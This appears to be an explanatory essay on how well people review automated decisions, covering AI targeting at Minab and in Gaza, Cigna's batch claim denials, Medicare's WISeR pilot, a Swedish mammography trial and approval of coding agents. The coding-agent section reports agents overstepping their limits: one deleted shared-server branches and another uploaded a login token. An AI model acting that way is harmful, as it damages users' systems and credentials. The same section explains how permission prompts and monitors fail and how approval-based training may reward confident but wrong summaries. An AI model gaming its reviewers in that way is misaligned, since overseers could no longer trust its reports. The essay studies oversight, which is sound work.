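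The approver probably had the least chance of catching the error. Someone who sees a building with a military label, a set of coordinates and a ranked list of weapons can judge whether the weapon suits the target, but can't tell that the label is wrong. An extra hour with the same screen wouldn't help much. Seeing the date of the imagery when approving the strike might have helped, because it would have given the officer a reason to ask for a newer picture. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, but we don't know whether Maven displayed the date.

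This differs from the experiments on time pressure, in which people had the evidence but not enough time to use it. At Minab, the military had years to examine the building. But if commanders went to war before analysts had verified the target list, time pressure earlier in the process could have done harm even if the person who approved the strike was in no hurry.

Damage assessment came too late for the people in the school, but it could have protected others. The first two stages, which the military finished within a week, establish basic facts such as whether a strike hit its intended target. On that measure alone, the Minab strike could count as a success, since the missiles hit the building at the chosen coordinates. A third stage examines all available intelligence, and CNN's sources said commanders almost always order it after a notable strike. By early July they had not ordered it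 for Minab. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.

The same sources said Central Command had "locked down" the investigators' interviews, although officers still launching strikes could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that this kind of follow-up matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can produce such errors faster. He added that militaries rarely ask for software features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them.

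### Lavender and the 20-second check

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raised a different problem because reviewers reportedly spent almost no time on each target. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham on a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender rated how likely individual residents of Gaza were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

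The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was male. One described the human role as "a stamp of approval". According to the report, the army used Lavender this way after it checked a sample and found that the system was right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved the whole list in 26 eight-hour days.

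Checking a target's sex could reveal only one kind of mistake. The officer might notice if Lavender had flagged a woman who had a militant's old phone, but the check would not reveal that it had flagged the militant's brother instead of him. The number of errors reviewers caught therefore depended on what they checked as well as how long they took.

The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check their claims against the army's records. But much of the army's reply concerns its rules, while the officers were describing what they did, so both could be true if analysts didn't follow the rules.

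More review time might have helped in Gaza if the officers had also had evidence about who the person was. In the Minab case, the reviewers needed newer information more than extra time with the old record.

### The case for speed

Faster targeting can save lives on the side that has it. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credits AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. At the old speed, a crew might have flown past a missile battery before anyone could warn them. Errors in these warnings are also less harmful than errors in choosing targets, because a false warning may send an aircraft on a detour, while a strike on the wrong target can kill a classroom of children.

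Commanders also argue that speed helps people make decisions. In March, Admiral Cooper said AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". This argument is strong for a mobile missile launcher, which may fire or drive away while analysts are still discussing it, but weaker for a building that has stood for decades. An attacker may still want to strike many fixed sites at once, before the enemy can prepare, but it can verify them in the weeks before the attack.

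Speed didn't bring the result the US government wanted either. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the military had mostly exhausted its list of targets, yet O'Connor reported that the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He also said operators have very little time to make sure each target is legitimate, and he expects mistakes as a result.

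Supporters of AI targeting also claim, with little public evidence, that it reduces civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept, examined Somalia, where US special forces began using Maven's software in December 2017. It found that civilian harm then increased, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

The Somali findings don't show that Maven caused the increase in civilian harm. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and more frequent strikes could have killed more civilians without any change in technology. The military keeps secret how many of the strikes used Maven. Still, anyone who claims the software made strikes safer needs to explain why the harm rose, and the military hasn't released the data needed for a fair test.

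Shabibi also describes a case in which speed seems to have mattered more directly. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and badly injured a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians, and never released the results of a second review.

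If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person wrongly judged it to be a threat. A human made that decision, as policy requires, but had to make it during a raid, and nobody had noticed the vehicle until the software detected it. Better detection gives people more to judge, and unless they also get more time or better evidence, some of those extra judgements will be wrong.

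### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on this question is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't set a minimum review time or say what evidence an approver must see. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government said that no single level of judgment suits every situation.

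This flexibility makes sense for weapons like the Patriot, whose crews in 2003 had about a minute to respond to an apparent attack. A rule requiring an hour of review would have made the weapon useless. But a flexible standard is also easy to meet. The directive mainly covers what a weapon can do without a person, whereas Maven recommends targets to people, who then order the strikes. Firing a missile at coordinates an officer chose seems to satisfy the policy even if the officer relied on a seven-year-old picture.

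Other rules deal more directly with that failure. The Decoder notes that US doctrine requires commanders to distinguish military from civilian objects, so a commander who approves a target in Maven remains responsible for whether it is a military one. The weakness is that the formal check of the underlying intelligence is optional. Making it compulsory for fixed targets would probably help more than asking for a higher level of human judgement, but it would need analysts, whom Shanahan says the military has struggled to find.

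At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval might not ensure human control over decisions in which AI plays a large part (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Diplomatic agreements have been even less detailed. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put that in a written statement, according to Voice of America. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

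Even a written promise of human involvement would need to specify what the human does. The officers Abraham interviewed were involved for 20 seconds per target, while American analysts were involved with the Minab target for years. A more useful agreement might require each side to record when someone last verified a target and what evidence the approver saw. Neither government is likely to let the other inspect such records, but keeping them would at least help each investigate its own mistakes.

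## Medical review at scale: insurance denials and breast screening

Nobody outside the US military knows how long an officer looked at the Minab target before approving it. Medicine has better records of what happens when software sorts large numbers of cases and a doctor makes the final decision. At the American insurer Cigna, doctors denied claims in batches and seem to have added almost nothing to the software's output. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, software decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and the radiologists found more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings.

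### Cigna's batch denials

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of its medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, signed the denial letter. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the same director had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

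The system behind the letter, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), lists tests and treatments, each with the illnesses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If a claim pairs a test or treatment with a diagnosis not listed for it, the software marks the claim for denial. Former employees said medical directors then signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Matching codes against a list is much simpler than modern AI, but a doctor who signs these denials is in the same position as anyone who approves a language model's output in bulk.

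Company records showed more than 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each:

| Time per claim | Doctors' time for 300,000 claims |
|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds (Cigna's average) | 100 hours |
| 30 seconds | 2,500 hours |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours |

Spending five minutes on each claim would have required more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months. Three medical directors handled about 264,000 of the claims. The busiest signed 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed and about five working years at five minutes each.

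Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said that small claims used to cost more to review than to pay. Former executives put the cost of processing a denial at a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve-function test to the list, and estimated that it would then refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refused claim, less than a conventional review would have cost. Without batch signatures, Cigna would therefore probably have kept paying these claims rather than have a doctor review them carefully. Cigna added the test despite a warning in its own presentation of "a negative customer experience".

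Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to explain the figures in its records that former Cigna doctors said represented denials. The company also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. That is true of the care under review, but a patient who has just paid an unexpected $350 may skip the next test.

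Muney defends the list by saying that it identifies claims Cigna has a right to refuse, and that everyone gains when insurers don't pay for unneeded tests. He may be right about most of the claims. But van Terheyden's case shows how a sensible-looking rule can fail. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

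### Lawsuits and the rule that a clinician must decide

Many states already required a doctor's review before an insurer could refuse a claim on medical grounds. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that executives thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator said medical directors would have difficulty complying with state law if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output.

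Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) named six plaintiffs, who sought benefits under the federal law on employers' health plans and made other claims. In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the suit to go ahead. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), he also ruled that none of the six had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits, but he let them amend that claim.

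InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients who sue have difficulty knowing whether PxDx was used, because a denial letter signed by a doctor needn't reveal how the doctor decided.

The case has moved slowly since then. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff, leaving two. In a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed on 24 August, both sides asked for more time to gather evidence. At that point the judge had not decided whether the remaining plaintiffs could represent other patients or whether 1.2 seconds counts as a review.

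California's legislature acted faster, and its Physicians Make Decisions Act has been in force since January 2025. The law bars AI systems and other software tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. It requires a licensed physician or other competent clinician to make that decision after considering the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

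The requirement that a clinician decide would change little at a company whose doctors already sign every denial. The requirement to consider the patient's history is more demanding, because a doctor who never opens the file can't meet it. The Act sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would need records of what the doctor opened and for how long. Cigna's spreadsheets show that insurers can keep such records. State insurance law generally doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, or to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

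### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 Medicare began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. It applies to 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Before treating a patient, doctors ask whether the insurer will pay, a step called prior authorisation. Private companies review these requests with the help of AI.

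Unlike PxDx, WISeR deals with treatment that hasn't happened yet. Virtix Health reviews requests in Washington state, and its statement *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* says the AI can approve a request but can't refuse one. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* confirms that a human clinician must review every denial. Doctors can resubmit a refused request with more documents or discuss it with the reviewers, and they can appeal if Medicare later refuses the claim. They can also treat the patient first and face a detailed review before payment, according to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

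The reviewing clinicians work for the companies, however, and the companies receive a share of what Medicare saves. Courthouse News reports a claim by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, that the share can be as high as 20 percent. A company forfeits its fee if the patient wins on appeal. Leaving aside quality adjustments, its expected income from a denial is

**share of savings × value of the treatment × (1 − chance of reversal)**

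With a 20 percent share, denying a $5,000 treatment earns $900 on average if the chance of reversal is one in ten, while approving it earns nothing. Forfeiting the fee removes the reward for a bad denial but doesn't make approval more profitable, so the programme needs some other deterrent.

CMS scores the companies on accuracy and speed, and can withhold their payments or remove them from the programme. But contract records that EFF obtained by suing the agency show low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. A company that increased its denials by more than about 11 percent would earn more even after a 10 percent cut, if the extra denials were worth as much as the others and were overturned on appeal at the same rate. The threat of removal is probably a stronger deterrent than the scores.

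The same records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* quotes a March 2026 letter in which CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Virtix says that most refusals result from incomplete paperwork, which doctors can correct. The high numbers could come from overuse of these treatments, poor paperwork or wrongful denials, and we can't determine which from the totals.

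PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62 percent of requests in Texas are approved on first submission, and that the share rises to 84 percent after physician review. If both figures describe the same requests, 22 of every 38 that the first stage did not approve, or 58 percent, later succeeded. Unlike Cigna's doctors, these reviewers evidently did more than agree with a machine. But a high override rate may also mean that the first stage works poorly, and some of the doctors making the requests may have sent better documents before the review.

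Delay has caused many of the complaints. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous", while officials said prior authorisation can reduce fraud and control costs. Companies are supposed to answer requests within three days, but one answer took 83 days. In an April survey, hospitals in Washington state said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Virtix says its average response time fell from almost nine days at the start to half a day by the eleventh week.

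Under a consent rule, treatment can't go ahead until a reviewer approves it, so a delay has the same effect as a refusal while it lasts. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, avoided this at first. Its software wasn't ready and CMS would not postpone the launch, so the company told CMS it would approve every request automatically until the software worked. Once reviews began, Ohio doctors complained of waiting weeks for answers while their patients were in pain. Hanson cautions that CMS's letters to the companies don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

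Who makes the decisions is also disputed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for some claims to the companies. Think Global Health reports an engineer's claim that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the companies' technology plays little or no role. Both accounts may be accurate, since the auditors were interpreting an official document and the engineer was describing practice.

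Congress has so far left the pilot running, and in July the Senate voted along party lines against ending it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The temporary law that funds the pilot expires on 11 December 2026, although CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. A 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, where a delay of several weeks would be far more dangerous.

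### One radiologist or two

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists are in short supply, according to Lund University's account of the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. The trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms were worth a second reading.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. About 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance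 in breast screening*.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found, the recalls and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnose between two rounds of screening or within two years of a woman's last one.

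| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

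The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected, so there were very few extra false alarms. Radiologists did 181 readings for each cancer found with AI and 419 without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women showed a smaller gain in detection, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). In the full trial, the gain was 29 percent and clearly significant.

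The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and the data were compatible with anything from a 35 percent decrease to an 18 percent increase. The trial therefore showed that one reader with AI was not much worse than two readers without it at avoiding missed cancers, but it didn't show that one reader with AI was better.

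Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Detecting such cancers also raises measured sensitivity. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8 to 78.4 percent, although nobody would have benefited. The actual result is probably much better than that. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by a panel, took their type as a sign of real benefit, since most were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. If the panel is right, later screening rounds should find fewer advanced cancers in the AI group.

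### Automation bias among mammogram readers

The Swedish result is compatible with the experiment described earlier, in which wrong suggestions drastically reduced the accuracy of even very experienced readers among 27 radiologists. That experiment measured what happened when the advice was wrong, while MASAI measured results across all women. A tumour that a radiologist in Sweden overlooked because the program had marked nothing would count as a missed cancer if it came to light before the next screening. The totals therefore include much of the harm from automation bias, and that harm, whatever its size, did not outweigh the benefit of the software.

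The totals can't show how many cancers the radiologists would have found if they had relied on the software less. Radiologists have little reason to stay suspicious when reading screening images, because so few show cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes the work as reading hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer. In MASAI, screening found cancer in about six women per thousand. A radiologist who stopped looking carefully whenever the program marked nothing would still be right almost every time, and might take years to notice the habit.

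One safeguard is to hide the software's result so that radiologists can't copy it. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's assessment. An examination with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

A screening programme can hide the result and still keep the savings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found about 4 percent more cancers in that trial than two radiologists did. AI alone found about 2 percent fewer, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. The second figure weakens any defence of the human reader based on detection alone, although a programme also has to decide which suspicious findings justify a recall.

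MASAI tested one version of one product at four sites and enrolled women over 20 months. Radiologists may come to depend more on the system over ten years, and a clinic with less experienced readers may have more automation bias from the start. Neither possibility is a good reason to go back to double reading everywhere, but hospitals that adopt the system should keep counting their interval cancers, and could have a second radiologist read a random sample of low-score images without seeing the score.

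### How the two reviews differed

Cigna's doctors and the Swedish radiologists both reviewed cases that software had sorted, but the radiologists had the same image the software had used and could see a tumour the software had missed. According to two former Cigna doctors, the claims marked for denial didn't even include the patient's sex. As at Minab, more time with the same screen would not have helped much. The 25,000 hours in the calculation would have been useful only if the doctors had spent them reading files.

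Cigna also profited when its doctors agreed with the software. It sent each medical director a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled, and a doctor who stopped to read files would have looked slow. In Sweden, the national screening programme had an interest in saving radiologists' time, but a radiologist gained nothing by agreeing with the software about a particular woman. The researchers also judged the system mainly by the number of cancers it missed, so they would have noticed if saving time had led to more missed cancers.

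Errors were also much more likely to come to light in Sweden. If a radiologist recalled a healthy woman, further tests would usually show that she was healthy. If screening missed a cancer, the researchers counted it when another doctor diagnosed it within two years. This feedback is slow, and the radiologist may never hear about the missed cancer, but the people running the programme do.

Cigna relied on patients to report its mistakes, but it estimated in one document that only 5 percent would appeal. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, described the reasoning from the insurer's side: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" Suppose that a tenth of the 300,000 denials were wrong. If 5 percent of those 30,000 patients appealed, Cigna would learn of 1,500 errors and miss the other 28,500. Even 5 percent may be too high. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing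 that customers appealed only about 0.2 percent of 49 million denials in 2021.

Appeals may become easier. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, by the health policy research group KFF, points out that patients and their doctors can use AI to prepare appeals. More appeals would reveal more errors, though insurers would still hear mainly from people with the time and confidence to object.

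Finally, the software directed doctors' attention differently in the two cases. MASAI removed the second reader from most examinations and kept one for those with the highest scores. This resembles the rule from the fact-checking experiment, in which software decides the cases where its confidence is high and people decide the rest, but it is more cautious because a radiologist still read every image. The PxDx list could have served a similar purpose. A mismatch between test and diagnosis is a good reason to look at a patient's file, which may explain it, but at Cigna a mismatch meant that nobody looked at the file.

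Cigna might have been able to afford a short look at each flagged claim. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, five minutes costs about $17, or an eighth of the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each refused nerve test. The full cost would be higher, since the few hundred dollars that former executives quoted probably includes work by nurses and other staff. If Cigna considered this too expensive, it could have checked a sample. Reading a random 1 percent of the 300,000 files for five minutes each would have taken 250 hours and measured the share of wrong denials to within about one percentage point.

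## Approving the work of coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents have more reason to check the work than Cigna's doctors, who signed decisions about strangers' claims and lost little if they were wrong. The programmers asked for the work and have to deal with any mistakes in it. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language, reads an existing program, changes its files, runs commands and tests what it has written. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor are well-known examples. Their developers have published figures on how people supervise them, so outsiders can compare how often people approve an agent's proposals with how often they catch a bad one.

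### What a programmer can see and refuse

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add refunds to a billing program. The programmer can steer or stop the work at five points:

| Point | What the programmer sees | What the programmer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Their own request and standing instructions | Rule out files, commands or methods in advance |
| Plan | A written proposal, before the agent edits the program | Approve it, rewrite it or send it back |
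| Permission prompt | One command or edit the agent wants to make | Allow it, refuse it or switch off similar prompts |
| Automated tests | Which tests pass and which fail | Demand a fix or write more tests |
| Finished change | Every line that differs from the old version | Accept, edit or reject it |

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the middle steps in Claude Code. In plan mode, the agent explores the program and writes a proposal, but normally can't edit the program until the user approves. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. In the spending example, this kind of right to amend helped the city council far more than a right only to refuse. After approval, Claude Code in manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and OpenAI lists the requests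 that need approval, such as edits outside the permitted folders or visits to a new website.

These prompts require consent. Users can also interrupt an agent while it works, which is a veto.

Checking an agent's code and checking its actions are separate jobs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Someone who read only the finished code could have missed both. Conversely, a mistake in the refund rule could pass every permission prompt, because the programmer did ask the agent to edit the billing file.

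A single prompt can also be hard to judge. When a phone app asks to use the camera, the owner knows what a camera does. But *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, notes that a coding agent may ask to run a command it has only just chosen. The command may just run a script, in which case whether it is safe depends on what the script contains.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about what they do before, during and after an agent's work. Most put their effort into instructions and plans beforehand and into review afterwards, and rarely watched the agent work. How closely they read the result depended on its purpose. One approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on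 prototypes. Several found review slow because they hadn't written the code, and each correction meant rereading the whole change in case the agent had altered something else. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, so habits elsewhere may differ.

### Approving more and interrupting more

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier engineering post reported 93 percent. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents.

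Anthropic thinks the 97 percent figure suggests that many people click through by reflex. They may, but an override rate can't show that unless we also know how many of the prompts were harmful. Even OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which can't get bored, approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

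To test for carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Anthropic's screening software blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent for commands shown early in a session to about 5 percent for those shown after 50 or more prompts.

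Anthropic was comparing the testers with a product it wanted to make the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so real users may well do better on their own machines. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss because the stakes were equally low throughout. However, careless testers may have reached 50 prompts more often, which could also produce a decline.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that experienced users more often let the agent run without any manual approval, but also interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share passes 40 percent. Interruptions rise from 5 percent of turns among new users to about 9 percent among experienced ones, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

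The two trends are consistent if people are moving from approving each command in advance to stepping in only when they want to stop one. An experienced user who has switched off the prompts has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad command, whereas a new user can refuse it at the prompt. Practice may also help people recognise when an agent is going wrong.

Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and the product's settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each step. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start. The increase in interruptions doesn't measure how many errors users caught. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32 percent, stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent, and had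 already received enough help in 7 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

A veto also works only if someone is watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a problem. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. The agent itself may then raise a problem. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, although Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

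### Hidden defects and confident reviewers

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people review finished code. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom said they had noticed their own lack of care only after something went wrong. The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a hidden defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third, in varying order.

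Participants had to use the agent and pass automated checks before submitting their work. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Correct code and code with a hidden defect both passed, while a visible failure produced a failed check and a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on when they were satisfied.

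Participants readily spotted visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent (one of the 72 tasks had no usable result). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, or 79 percent, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed to fix a defect as when they succeeded, so asking them whether they were sure would have caught few of the mistakes.

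Very few people skipped checking altogether. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. One task, to compute a running total of a customer's charges, shows why the rest could fail despite some effort. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code.

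Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time went on repairing the defect after finding it, so we can't conclude that five more minutes would have been enough for the others to fix it. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by their on-screen activity could easily reward the wrong people.

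After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had actually performed. They then fixed 51 percent of the hidden defects, up from 28 percent. They checked about as often as before but aimed their checks better. Practice may explain some of the gain, and a few participants suspected a trap, but the result suggests that people can improve quickly when they learn what they missed.

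A visible failure seemed to sharpen participants' attention only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50 percent) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are very small: the first group had 12 people and the second had six, and one more success would have doubled the second figure. Overall, participants did about equally well on hidden defects before and after a visible failure. The researchers call the result suggestive, and it needs repeating with more people before anyone builds a product around it.

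The tasks were also short and artificial, and their difficulty varied: participants fixed 8 percent of the defects in one and 75 percent in another. The 39 percent figure therefore applies to these particular defects. Professional teams have colleagues who review the code again, but they also must understand far larger programs.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who supervise agents. When an agent does the work, its user gets less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and solving problems, and beginners may never learn to do these things. The user then understands less of what the agent is doing and relies more on fluent explanations when approving its work.

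If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate coding agents, tired reviewers will reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Future agents will then produce more of these, and reviewers will look even less closely. Developers can cause this feedback loop unintentionally, just by measuring approval when they want correct work.

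Some of these steps have stronger evidence than others. The drop from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers supports the claim that attention fades within a session. Dhanorkar's interviews support the claim about shortcuts, since developers treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. The claim about lasting skill loss has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of skill loss among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. Neither study followed programmers who supervise agents, and the second measured brain activity instead of the ability to catch a mistake.

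*Looks Fine to Me* offers a small test of the argument. Beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, so losing programming skill would probably make people worse reviewers. But participants with more experience of AI agents did about as well as those with less. They might have done worse if heavy use had already seriously damaged their skills. The study had only 36 participants, however, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and skilled programmers may be the ones who use agents most, which could hide any damage. One person interviewed beforehand felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty".

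Mitchell and colleagues propose more than 20 remedies for developers and employers. Some have the user think first, for example by recording a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. Others save attention by grouping related actions into one review or having software check whatever needs no judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have people regularly work without AI, and stop setting targets that punish careful review. They could also plant known errors and give a reviewer who misses them a rest or more training.

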